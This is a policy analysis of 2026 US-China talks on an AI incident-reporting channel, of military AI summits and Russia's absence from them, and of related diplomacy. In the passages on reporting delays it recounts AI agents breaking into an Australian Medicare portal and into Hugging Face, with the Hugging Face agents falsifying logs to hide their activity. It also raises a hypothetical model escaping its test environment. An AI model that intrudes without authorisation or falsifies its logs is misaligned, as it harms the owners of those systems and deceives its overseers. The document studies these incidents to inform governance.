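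Trump met Xi in Beijing in mid-May. That week Bessent told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries were worried about misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs.

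China announced the dialogue first, on 19 May, when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to launch intergovernmental talks on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not yet made a formal announcement, though Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed the talks in interviews.

Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials also expected the dialogue to give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for the United States to attend, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

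### The September agreement

On 7 September reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether a dialogue would take place within weeks. Its spokesperson confirmed only that the two sides were in communication about AI, Xinhua reported. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, China's lead official on trade with the United States, held the first round less than two weeks later, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. The round was part of a larger negotiation about tariffs. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", which is consistent with the two countries having already held talks in Geneva in 2024.

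CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported that Bessent thought the weekend had been "very successful". China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. We can learn very little from that description, because the commerce ministry used the same three adjectives two months later for talks about farm products. Someone involved in the talks on the Chinese side gave more detail, telling the commentary account Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to discuss specific questions in November. Wallstreetcn republished the commentary as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.

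The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* quoted the passage on AI. The two countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", but had only "agreed to establish" a channel for incidents. China's one-page statement gave little detail, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but it contained the same two commitments.

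The American and Chinese readouts from Geneva had disagreed about what the talks were for. The 2026 texts nearly match, and the remaining differences are small:

- **The name.** The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Three days later Guo was still calling the subject AI.
- **The date.** The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese statement put it in November.
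- **The wider setting.** When a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, he said the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

The name might cause trouble later because American officials use "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. Someone who takes "SI incident" literally could think it covers only extremely powerful models, and decide that a break-in by a less capable AI agent was not worth reporting.

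The texts were easier to agree on because they leave the hard questions open. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The aim had also changed since May, when Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The September agreement is mostly about what happens after something has gone wrong.

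### November, and a round that left no trace

On 6 November, He spoke by video with Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) covered the call in one sentence and did not mention what they discussed. In a speech in New York four days later, covered in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This goes well beyond the September texts and is closer to what American officials had hoped to discuss in Geneva.

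The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 then reported that both sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November and that their teams had already discussed the agenda, the topics and who would attend. No other outlet is known to have given that date.

There is no known record that the round took place, and press coverage up to 4 December mentions no meeting on 27 November, postponement or cancellation. The press could have missed a short notice on a ministry's website, and the two sides may have met quietly, as they nearly did on 6 November. But when they held their first farm talks on 23 and 24 November, China's commerce ministry described them the next day, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). If the AI round took place, neither government seems to have had a result it wanted to publicise.

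The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November did not settle how the channel would work. Its best-known AI result was the understanding about human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way to notify each other of incidents, which is weaker than the White House's wording in September.

### Who has to know first

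Paul Triolo, who specialises in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

Both countries already have parts of such a system. China has its 2025 guidelines on AI security incidents, and California has its 24-hour reporting rule. But California's rule is a state law, so state officials would have to pass a report to Washington before Washington could share it with Beijing.

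Triolo expects that the channel would also need its own technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls, so Chinese officials may wonder what else the department would do with their reports. In China the job might go to CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, but its staff would need permission to talk to foreigners. Getting that permission could cause a delay like the one after the aircraft collision of 2001. Both governments could approve a standard first message in advance, so that the officer on duty could send it without asking anyone.

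### Which incidents to report

Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings instead expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

| Incident | Triolo's test (access) | Chan's test (harm) |
|---|---|---|
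| An American agent enters a Chinese health portal and damages nothing | Report | Probably no report |
| A Chinese agent accidentally shuts down an American hospital | Report | Report |
| An American agent breaks into an American company | Report, read literally | Report only if the harm is serious |
| A model escapes its test environment but reaches no outside system | No report | No report |

A reporting test based on access can be applied quickly, but it would generate a lot of reports, many of them about incidents that hurt nobody. Harm is a better measure of importance, but by the time anyone has established it, the recipient of the report can no longer prevent it. The two governments could combine the tests by requiring an immediate warning about access to hospitals, power stations and banks, and a periodic summary of everything else.

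Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, sorts incidents by cause, separating accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Her first category would include the last row of the table, which is the case closest to loss of control and probably the one governments would least like to disclose.

The Chinese agenda, as Yuyuan Tantian described it, is close to these American proposals. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a severe loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The commentary is not an official position, but it drew on a source in the talks.

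### What a message can prove

A claim that an intrusion was an accident is more credible if it includes the times of the intrusion, the network addresses the agent used and the accounts it took over. The recipient can check these details against its own records, as Moscow did with President Johnson's claim about American aircraft in 1967. It can also use them to block the agent, which a real attacker would be unlikely to want.

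The sender may be wrong about the details. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. A government that relied on such logs could unknowingly send its rival false information. Companies would therefore have to keep copies of their logs where their own agents can't alter them.

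A useful message can also give away secrets. An explanation of how the agent got in may reveal a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and both governments have hackers who could use that flaw elsewhere. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that its durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A first message could leave out the flaw and list only the machines to disconnect. The sender could provide the technical explanation after the software's maker has released a fix.

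Governments will also be tempted not to report incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting an incident does a government 2 units of harm, through embarrassment and what it reveals. If the government stays silent and the other side traces the incident anyway, the harm is 10 units, because the intrusion looks like a concealed attack. When the chance of discovery is *q*, silence does 10*q* units of harm on average, so reporting is less harmful only if *q* is greater than 1/5. A government in this position would report an agent that had crashed a hospital's computers and left obvious traces, but not one that had copied a few files and had a one-in-ten chance of being traced. The channel would then mostly carry news that the other side was likely to discover anyway. These reports would still be useful, because they would arrive sooner and include an explanation.

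Company reporting also misses cases where a criminal downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented computers, because the developer can't see the misuse. Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times. Where those models are open-weight, a warning would have to come from the victims first, so the misuse that first brought Washington to the talks is among the hardest for the channel to detect.

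Sisson thinks the leaders of both countries should quickly be told of any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Most incidents should stay well below that level, because a technical question that goes to a president becomes a political one and takes longer to answer.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September.

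Such a delay can arise in three places. The company may not notice what its agent has done. It may notice but take weeks to investigate, consult its lawyers and decide whom to tell. Or it may tell its own government, which then fails to pass the news on. The two dates alone do not show how much of the 84 days each stage took, but a line between governments can shorten only the third. Australia and the United States are close allies that share intelligence, and both belong to the network of AI safety institutes, so American officials who knew about the intrusion could easily have found someone in Canberra to tell. Most of the delay therefore probably arose before the news reached any government, in which case Triolo's domestic reporting rules would have helped more than a hotline.

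The Hugging Face intrusion came to light much faster. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. By 20 July, OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

The size of the attack explains some of the difference, since hundreds of agents are easier to notice than one. It also helped that Hugging Face, a technology company, could disclose the attack itself without waiting for OpenAI. Even so, for four days the public knew of an attack that OpenAI had not yet linked to its own agents. That delay was awkward between two American companies, and it could have been dangerous if the victim had been in China.

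### The same agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose that on 18 June the agent had instead entered the records system of a hospital in Chengdu. The two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue, but it had not yet begun, and there was no incident channel.

If OpenAI had noticed first, it would have had few people to call, and quite possibly the incident would have gone unreported. The company does not offer its services in China, and its lawyers would have been nervous about admitting to a foreign state that its software had broken into a hospital. It could have told the American government, but the official who took the report would have had no counterpart for AI incidents in Beijing. The embassy could have contacted the foreign ministry, or Bessent could have called He Lifeng, though a treasury secretary does not usually call a vice-premier about one hospital's patient records.

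If the hospital had noticed first, it would have reported an intrusion to the Chinese authorities, who might have traced it to computers in the United States and would then probably have suspected American spies. In 2022 China publicly accused the US National Security Agency of hacking a university in Xi'an, and officials who suspected another such case would have had little reason to ask Washington for an explanation. If they had asked, Washington would have checked with its agencies and truthfully denied involvement, but Beijing would not have believed it.

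With a working channel, OpenAI would have had to report to an American office within a day or so of discovering the intrusion. That office would have sent CNCERT the times, addresses and accounts, and CNCERT would have checked them against the hospital's records and told the hospital what to disconnect. If the hospital had noticed first, CNCERT would have sent the same details to the American office and asked whether any company recognised them. The second route matters more because it works even when the company has noticed nothing. It requires an American office that can ask every major developer and insist on an answer.

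On the Australian timetable, Beijing would have heard about the Chengdu intrusion on 10 September, nine days before the weekend when Bessent and He were due to meet. Officials in Washington might well have wanted to wait until after Xi's visit. A deadline in hours or days would make such a delay a clear breach of the agreement.

### Brakes, chips and copied models

As Xi's visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also ruled out sharing, saying that his country was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up". He said the Chinese "want to stop our progress"; in 2024 many Chinese experts suspected the same of the Americans. An incident channel is compatible with both of Trump's refusals, since a country can warn a rival about an agent without slowing its own laboratories or handing over a model. Bessent's plan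 to compare testing methods is harder to reconcile with them, because a good test can reveal a lot about the models it was written for.

On 16 November the administration moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Bessent thus leads the AI talks while his department drafts restrictions that the Chinese side resents. He can make sure that new rules do not surprise his own negotiators, but his power to change the chip rules also makes linkage, the tactic China used in 2024, more tempting for Beijing.

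So far Beijing has not publicly made the channel conditional on chips. In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, three days after the new rule, it called for closer coordination on AI risks and did not mention export controls. A week before the meeting, Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department for not blacklisting Megaspeed, a company that American officials connect with a smuggling investigation. The United States blacklisted the company on or shortly before 24 November, according to a headline in the Chinese magazine Caixin. If the AI round planned for 27 November fell through, the blacklisting could be one reason, but there is no evidence that it was.

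The investigation is part of a spying scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a relationship with a Chinese executive whom American intelligence reportedly suspects of espionage, but returned after Trump intervened. Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he had no idea she might be a spy, according to City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026). Espionage accusations had helped end exchanges between the two countries' nuclear laboratories, but Bessent and Trump both said Huang's case did not come up in Shenzhen.

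American officials and companies also accuse Chinese developers of *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Shortly before the May summit, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. Incident reports would not help anyone distill a model, because they contain none of its answers. Joint testing might, if it involved sharing test questions along with the best model's responses. Like Trump's refusal to share, the dispute harms the broad dialogue more than the narrow channel.

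### A safety line inside a trade negotiation

The Chinese commerce ministry treats the AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations, and the same two men, Bessent and He, lead both. In May, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* noted that the new Board of Trade, which deals with non-sensitive goods, left AI and advanced chips "outside the room". AI has since entered the wider trade talks through the two men. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested in May that discussing chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere for AI talks.

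The arrangement has some advantages. Bessent and He both have direct access to their presidents, and their teams are in regular contact. Unlike the 2024 dialogue, trade talks also have deadlines, so officials will have to keep meeting whatever they think of AI. The tariff truce runs until 10 January 2027, and China has suspended some of its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses until 27 January, according to VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc kêu gọi Mỹ "duy trì sự phát triển ổn định"*.

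The disadvantages are probably greater. A safety line that belongs to the same negotiation as the truce could collapse with it, or one side could withhold the line to get a better deal on tariffs. Negotiators also have to divide their time between AI and easier subjects. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that agricultural trade was simpler to advance than AI and chips, and that both sides might want to start with something easy. The farm group met in November, but there is no record of the AI dialogue meeting that month.

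Ministers could remove much of this risk by setting up the channel in the trade talks and then handing it to technical offices. Bessent and He would not have to take a call about a hospital, and the offices could keep exchanging messages while the ministers argued about tariffs.

### Whether a narrow channel can outlast the rivalry

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that neither position encourages restraint. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that summits would not change the American decision to compete with China. The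 next Congress may press for stricter chip controls when it takes office in January.

These are good reasons to expect little from the dialogue, but they count less against the incident channel. Rivals who intend to keep competing still have an interest in not mistaking an accident for an attack. McGuire himself thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said the most realistic goal was to start discussing how each country sees the dangers and what it can do about them at home.

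A stronger criticism is that the channel is used too late. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, called it a good first step but noted that notification happens only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. He is right that a warning would not have kept the agent out of the Medicare portal. But safety duties before release are much harder to agree on, because they would limit what American companies may sell, and Trump has refused to slow AI development. The channel might eventually help with this. Yuyuan Tantian argued that without a reporting system there would be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop.

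The two countries' military contacts are some evidence that a narrow channel can last. Defence officials held talks on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Days after the new chip rule, another group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between ships and aircraft, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Both groups have narrow subjects and meet regularly, and both met during the dispute. But a memorandum on preventing military accidents, which Beijing announced after the September summit, has moved slowly amid disagreement within the American administration.

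The AI channel has no such record yet. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) titled their paper *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, and the two governments could begin that habit before they settle on a threshold. The operators of the Cold War hotline sent each other test messages around the clock, so each side knew that the line worked and that someone was there. An American office and a Chinese one could do the same as soon as their governments name them.

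## The military AI summits and Russia's absence from them

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park leave weapons aside. Since 2023 governments have discussed them at separate meetings on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM to widen a debate that had dealt mainly with lethal autonomous weapons, according to RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025). These weapons pick and attack targets without further human action. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024) also includes intelligence, logistics, training, and command and control in the subject.

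Russia has endorsed none of the three REAIM texts, and the organisers of at least the first two summits did not invite it. Yet Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and is fighting a war in Ukraine in which both armies use drones with some automatic guidance.

### What the three summits agreed

The February 2023 summit in The Hague produced a "call to action". Its supporters agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions when armed forces use AI, and invited governments to write national strategies. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) said the aim was to put the subject higher on the political agenda. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) counted 57 endorsing states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023)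 put the number at 60.

The "Blueprint for Action", agreed in Seoul in September 2024, was more detailed. More than 90 states sent representatives and 61 supported it (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024*, 2024). The supporters endorsed "appropriate human involvement" in the use of AI and systems that are reliable and easier to explain. They also promised to keep human control over "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons (GZERO Media, 2024) and to stop terrorists from using AI to acquire weapons of mass destruction. China attended but did not endorse the text. Neither did India or Israel (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*, 2024).

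The text from A Coruña in Spain, REAIM (2026), has the most practical advice. Among other things, it asks governments to:

- review the legality of new AI-enabled weapons, and test them for the specific uses they are meant for;
- make sure that software which advises commanders supports human judgement and does not replace it, taking account of the operators' training and fatigue;
- keep records that let investigators reconstruct what happened, and report incidents;
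- consider voluntary confidence-building measures, such as joint exercises, visits to facilities and arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

The text warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it, and mentions superintelligence as a possible case. It claims to build on the Seoul document but does not repeat its nuclear pledge.

Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration on the day, and the United States and China did not, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. By the summer, the list of signatories in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45, still without either country.

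| Summit | Attendance | Endorsed | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 80 government representatives | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 90 states | 61 | Endorsed | Attended only | Not invited |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 states | 35, later 45 | Attended only | Attended only | Did not endorse; invitation unclear |

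The attendance figure for The Hague is the organisers' own, from a post quoted in Gizmodo's *Over 2,500 people attended REAIM, the first-of-its-kind international AI weapons summit* (2023). The Straits Times reported that China had endorsed neither earlier text, but GCSP's account and DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* both say it endorsed the 2023 text.

Support rose slightly in Seoul and then fell in A Coruña, where the text was even more specific. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the A Coruña process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even if they were not legally binding. Several delegates also blamed uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, are also missing from the A Coruña list. They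 may have been slow to sign, but they also have more reason than most to avoid limits that Russia has not accepted.

### Whether the hosts invited Russia

ThePrint reported in a preview of the summit in The Hague that the organisers did not invite Russia because of the war in Ukraine. DW and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada gave the same reason for Russia's absence from the Seoul summit. The evidence for this reason comes from the press, since the Dutch and South Korean governments did not mention Russia when they announced the summits' results.

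Russia did not endorse the A Coruña text. It is not publicly known whether Spain invited Russia to the summit or whether Russia attended. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, spoke of Russia there as a rival. He told Reuters that Russia and China were "moving very fast", and that this made it urgent both to develop military AI and to keep working on its responsible use. He said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma over whether to restrict themselves.

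### Russia's papers and votes

Russia has explained its views at length in Geneva, where governments have held formal expert talks on autonomous weapons since 2017. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The United States, China, Ukraine, India and Israel are also parties to the convention, so the talks bring Russia together with its main opponents and with the states that attended REAIM without signing.

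In a 2017 paper, Russia argued that the main problem in discussing lethal autonomous weapons was the lack of working examples. A 2019 paper, *Potential Opportunities and Limitations of Military Uses of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, made the military case for them, arguing that automatic systems could make fewer errors than human operators and so hit fewer civilians by accident, and that existing law was adequate. Russia has since opposed both a new treaty and a moratorium.

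Russia accepts that people should control autonomous weapons but wants each state to choose how. Its papers allow either a human operator or "an upper-level control system", which could presumably be another machine, to intervene and switch a weapon off. Russia also defines autonomous weapons narrowly, as unmanned systems that carry out their missions without any operator involvement. This definition might exclude a drone that finds its own target after an operator launches it, because the operator was involved at the start.

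Russia's votes in the UN General Assembly are consistent with these papers. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with Russia, Belarus, India and Mali against. A year later it passed a further resolution by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. That month the Netherlands and South Korea also brought the REAIM agenda to the Assembly in a resolution on military AI in general, which only Russia and North Korea voted against.

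Russia is less isolated than it was. In November 2025, an Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 for the next autonomous weapons resolution, and the United States and Israel joined Russia, Belarus and North Korea in opposing it.

Russia objects that these resolutions duplicate the work in Geneva, which it calls the best place for the subject. This may be sincere, but Russia also has more power in Geneva, where it can block any decision, than in New York, where it can be outvoted.

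### What a consensus rule does to a text

The Geneva group decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no member formally objects. In March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to approve the agenda for a week of talks, complaining that flight bans had kept its experts from travelling. The other delegations had to continue informally and could not take decisions.

But in 2019 Russia joined the rest of the Geneva group in adopting eleven guiding principles by consensus. One is that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines. Another requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Both reappear in the 2026 A Coruña text, which the United States, China and Russia have not endorsed, although all three accepted these two principles in 2019.

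An example with invented numbers may help to compare the costs of including and excluding a reluctant state. Suppose that four states are negotiating limits on autonomous weapons, and that the strictest limits each would accept, on a scale of 0 to 10, are 8, 7, 6 and 2. Consensus among all four gives a text of strength 2. If the others leave out the most reluctant state, they can agree on 6. Now suppose that this state owns half of the weapons, and multiply the strength of each text by the share of weapons it covers:

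- with the reluctant state, 2 × 1 = 2;
- without it, 6 × ½ = 3.

Exclusion looks better, but any members of the smaller group that border the excluded state may refuse to accept limits above 3 while its weapons remain unrestricted. The smaller group's text would then be worth only 3 × ½ = 1.5, less than the weak text that covers everyone.

Something similar happened with landmines. By 1996, consensus talks in Geneva had produced only modest restrictions, so Canada led willing states out of that forum, and they banned anti-personnel mines altogether in the Ottawa treaty of 1997. Most countries joined, but Russia, the United States and China did not. The ban held for decades and did much good. Then Russia laid mines across Ukraine. In 2025, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would leave the treaty because they were unwilling to give up a weapon that Russia could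 use against them.

Each government decides for itself whether to endorse a REAIM document, so China, India and Israel could not stop 61 others from supporting the Blueprint. Russia would have had no formal veto either. Its diplomats could have taken up time and argued for weaker wording, but the hosts could have ignored them. The risk of obstruction is therefore a fairly poor reason to keep Russia out of REAIM, though it is a good reason to keep a hostile state out of a body that works by consensus.

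### What the three presidents signed in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, the first joint meeting of the three countries' leaders, and issued a four-point declaration. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reported that the White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries had all published it, with the leaders and countries listed in different orders.

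The text, which Global Times reproduces in full in *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Its four points cover United Nations reform, refined petroleum supplies, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war. The Greek news site Newsbomb noted the absence of AI and Ukraine.

Putin told reporters that he, Trump and Xi had nonetheless talked about AI. According to Prime, a Russian state news agency, he said everyone had broadly agreed that certain uses of AI needed attention so that they did not threaten security. No American or Chinese confirmation is known. Key4biz's *Trump, Xi e Putin a Shenzhen* found that accounts of the three-way talks dealt mainly with Ukraine, nuclear arms, Iran and international security. It found that the leaders' views on AI came from their speeches at the wider Asia-Pacific summit and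 from Trump's separate meeting with Xi. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Xi, speaking to the other two, called for open channels and ways of managing crises, but not specifically for AI.

The subject may well have come up, since Xi often mentions it. But Putin had his own reason to report an agreement on it. He was in Shenzhen partly to promote Russia as a digital partner for Asian countries, and Key4biz pointed out that Russian industry cannot match America's or China's in AI. Even by his account, they agreed only that some unnamed uses deserve attention. Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed any global regulation of AI.

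The nuclear point is more useful. The three governments "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", which could cover the use of AI in nuclear warning and command systems. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired in February. The United States and China have each affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia is not known to have made the same pledge, so the dialogue would be an obvious place to ask for one.

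However, such phrases have a discouraging record. The declaration repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a line Ozimek traced to Ronald Reagan. Russia had last affirmed it with the other four permanent members of the Security Council in January 2022. Seven weeks later it invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats to keep others from intervening. In Shenzhen, Putin acknowledged that the new declaration was unambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to HeadTopics' *Trump Xi Putin Issue Peace Declaration at APEC 2026 Summit* (2026).

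### The Dutch approach to China

The Netherlands, one of REAIM's two founders, has continued to discuss military AI with China even though China did not sign the last two texts. On 25 November 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, met Wang Yi in Beijing and they issued a joint statement. Both sides "support strengthening" the multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations in it, according to a Xinhua report that 聯合新聞網 relayed in Chinese. They also agreed to consult on arms control and to keep talking about AI development and safety.

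Huang Jing, of Shanghai International Studies University, called the inclusion of military AI a very positive signal, in comments relayed by Sada El-Balad. It required little of China, which has long preferred the United Nations as the forum for AI and had endorsed REAIM's text in 2023. The statement, as Xinhua reported it, contained no commitment on any weapon. The consultations matter more, because Dutch officials can use them to ask China privately what it disliked about the Seoul and A Coruña texts.

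They took place during a serious quarrel over technology. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips but cannot sell its newest machines to China. The two countries are also in dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands that the Dutch government took control of in 2025. The same statement reaffirms their dialogue on export controls. Berendsen said during the visit that the Netherlands was trying to stop an American bill that could further restrict ASML's business in China, according to Global Times' *Dutch FM concludes China visit amid efforts to adjust China ties* (2026).

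No evidence suggests that the Dutch opposed tighter controls in return for friendly words about AI, and the Netherlands has its own commercial reason to protect ASML. The visit at least shows that a government can argue about chips and discuss military AI at the same time. But such a meeting was far less politically difficult for the Dutch than one with Russia would have been, because China had not invaded a European country.

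### Whether talks would reward the invasion

Those who would keep Russia out argue that an invitation is a reward. The Shenzhen meeting offers some evidence for this. Western governments had shunned Putin since 2022, and Prothom Alo's *Xi, Putin meet ahead of historic Trump trilateral summit* described fears that the three leaders would settle Ukraine's fate without Ukraine. They announced no such settlement, but Putin obtained a declaration that does not mention his war and says the International Criminal Court, which seeks his arrest for alleged war crimes, "must not abuse" its jurisdiction. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Democrats in the US Senate, called the summit a "historic embarrassment", according to HeadTopics.

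An invitation to REAIM would matter much less to Putin than a meeting with two presidents, but it might have driven other participants away. Ukraine endorsed the Seoul and A Coruña texts, and it knows more about fighting with drones than almost any other participant. Its government might have refused to attend a conference on responsible warfare with Russian officers, and some of its allies might have stayed away too. Avoiding this was probably a better reason for the hosts to exclude Russia than punishing it. Exclusion from a meeting without binding results is a trivial punishment compared with the sanctions on Russia's economy, which have not ended the war.

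Trump defended the opposite view in Shenzhen, saying that "No peace was ever forged by declining opportunities for engagement," as quoted in Financial Express' *Nuclear risks, supply of petroleum*. A more specific argument for engagement is that accidents with military AI are most dangerous between states that already expect an attack from each other. The Spanish list of 45 states includes Ukraine but not Russia, Pakistan but not India, and South Korea but not North Korea. It does include some rivals, such as Turkey with Greece and Cyprus, but the A Coruña text still recommends crisis communication mostly to governments that would have little trouble reaching each other.

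In September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Russia said it had not aimed at targets in Poland, while Polish leaders thought there were too many drones for an accident. Neither the drones' paths nor Russia's assurances could show whether the incursion was deliberate, and this would be even harder to determine if drones chose their own routes. Belarus, Russia's ally, had warned the Polish military that drones were approaching, and Poland's top general acknowledged that the warning had helped. Poland could use the warning without trusting Belarus or inviting it to a summit, because it could check the warning on radar.

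This suggests that the two arguments are mostly about different kinds of talks. Private meetings between officers do more to prevent accidents than a minister's speech and a group photograph, which do little for safety and give an aggressor some of the public standing it wants. The American and Soviet navies held such private meetings every year, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In March 2022, days after the invasion of Ukraine, the Pentagon opened a telephone line to the Russian defence ministry to avoid clashes near the war, and few people accused it of rewarding Putin.

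Military officers could discuss how drones behave when they lose contact with their operators, or which automatic defences might fire without an order. Russia might refuse, or lie about its own systems. Geneva would be a practical place to try, because Russian, Ukrainian and American delegations already go there for the talks on autonomous weapons. Delegates could meet alongside those talks without needing a summit invitation or having to agree on a text.

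## American refusals, the UN process and China's proposed organisation

The AI summit series can't leave out the United States, as the organisers of the military AI summits could leave out Russia, because American companies build most of the leading models. The American government attended the Paris summit in February 2025 but refused to sign the declaration, which made it an outside state in a series it had helped to start. A year later in New Delhi it signed, together with Britain, China and Russia, a declaration that does not contain the word "safety".

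Two other ways to seek broad agreement have emerged since the Paris summit. The United Nations has created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue, both of which the US government dislikes, and China has proposed its own organisation.

### Opposite objections in Paris

France had courted China well before its summit. When Xi Jinping visited Paris in May 2024, the two governments issued a joint declaration on AI in which they supported international cooperation on its risks and looked forward to China's participation in the summit. Nine months later, China sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, and signed the summit's statement.

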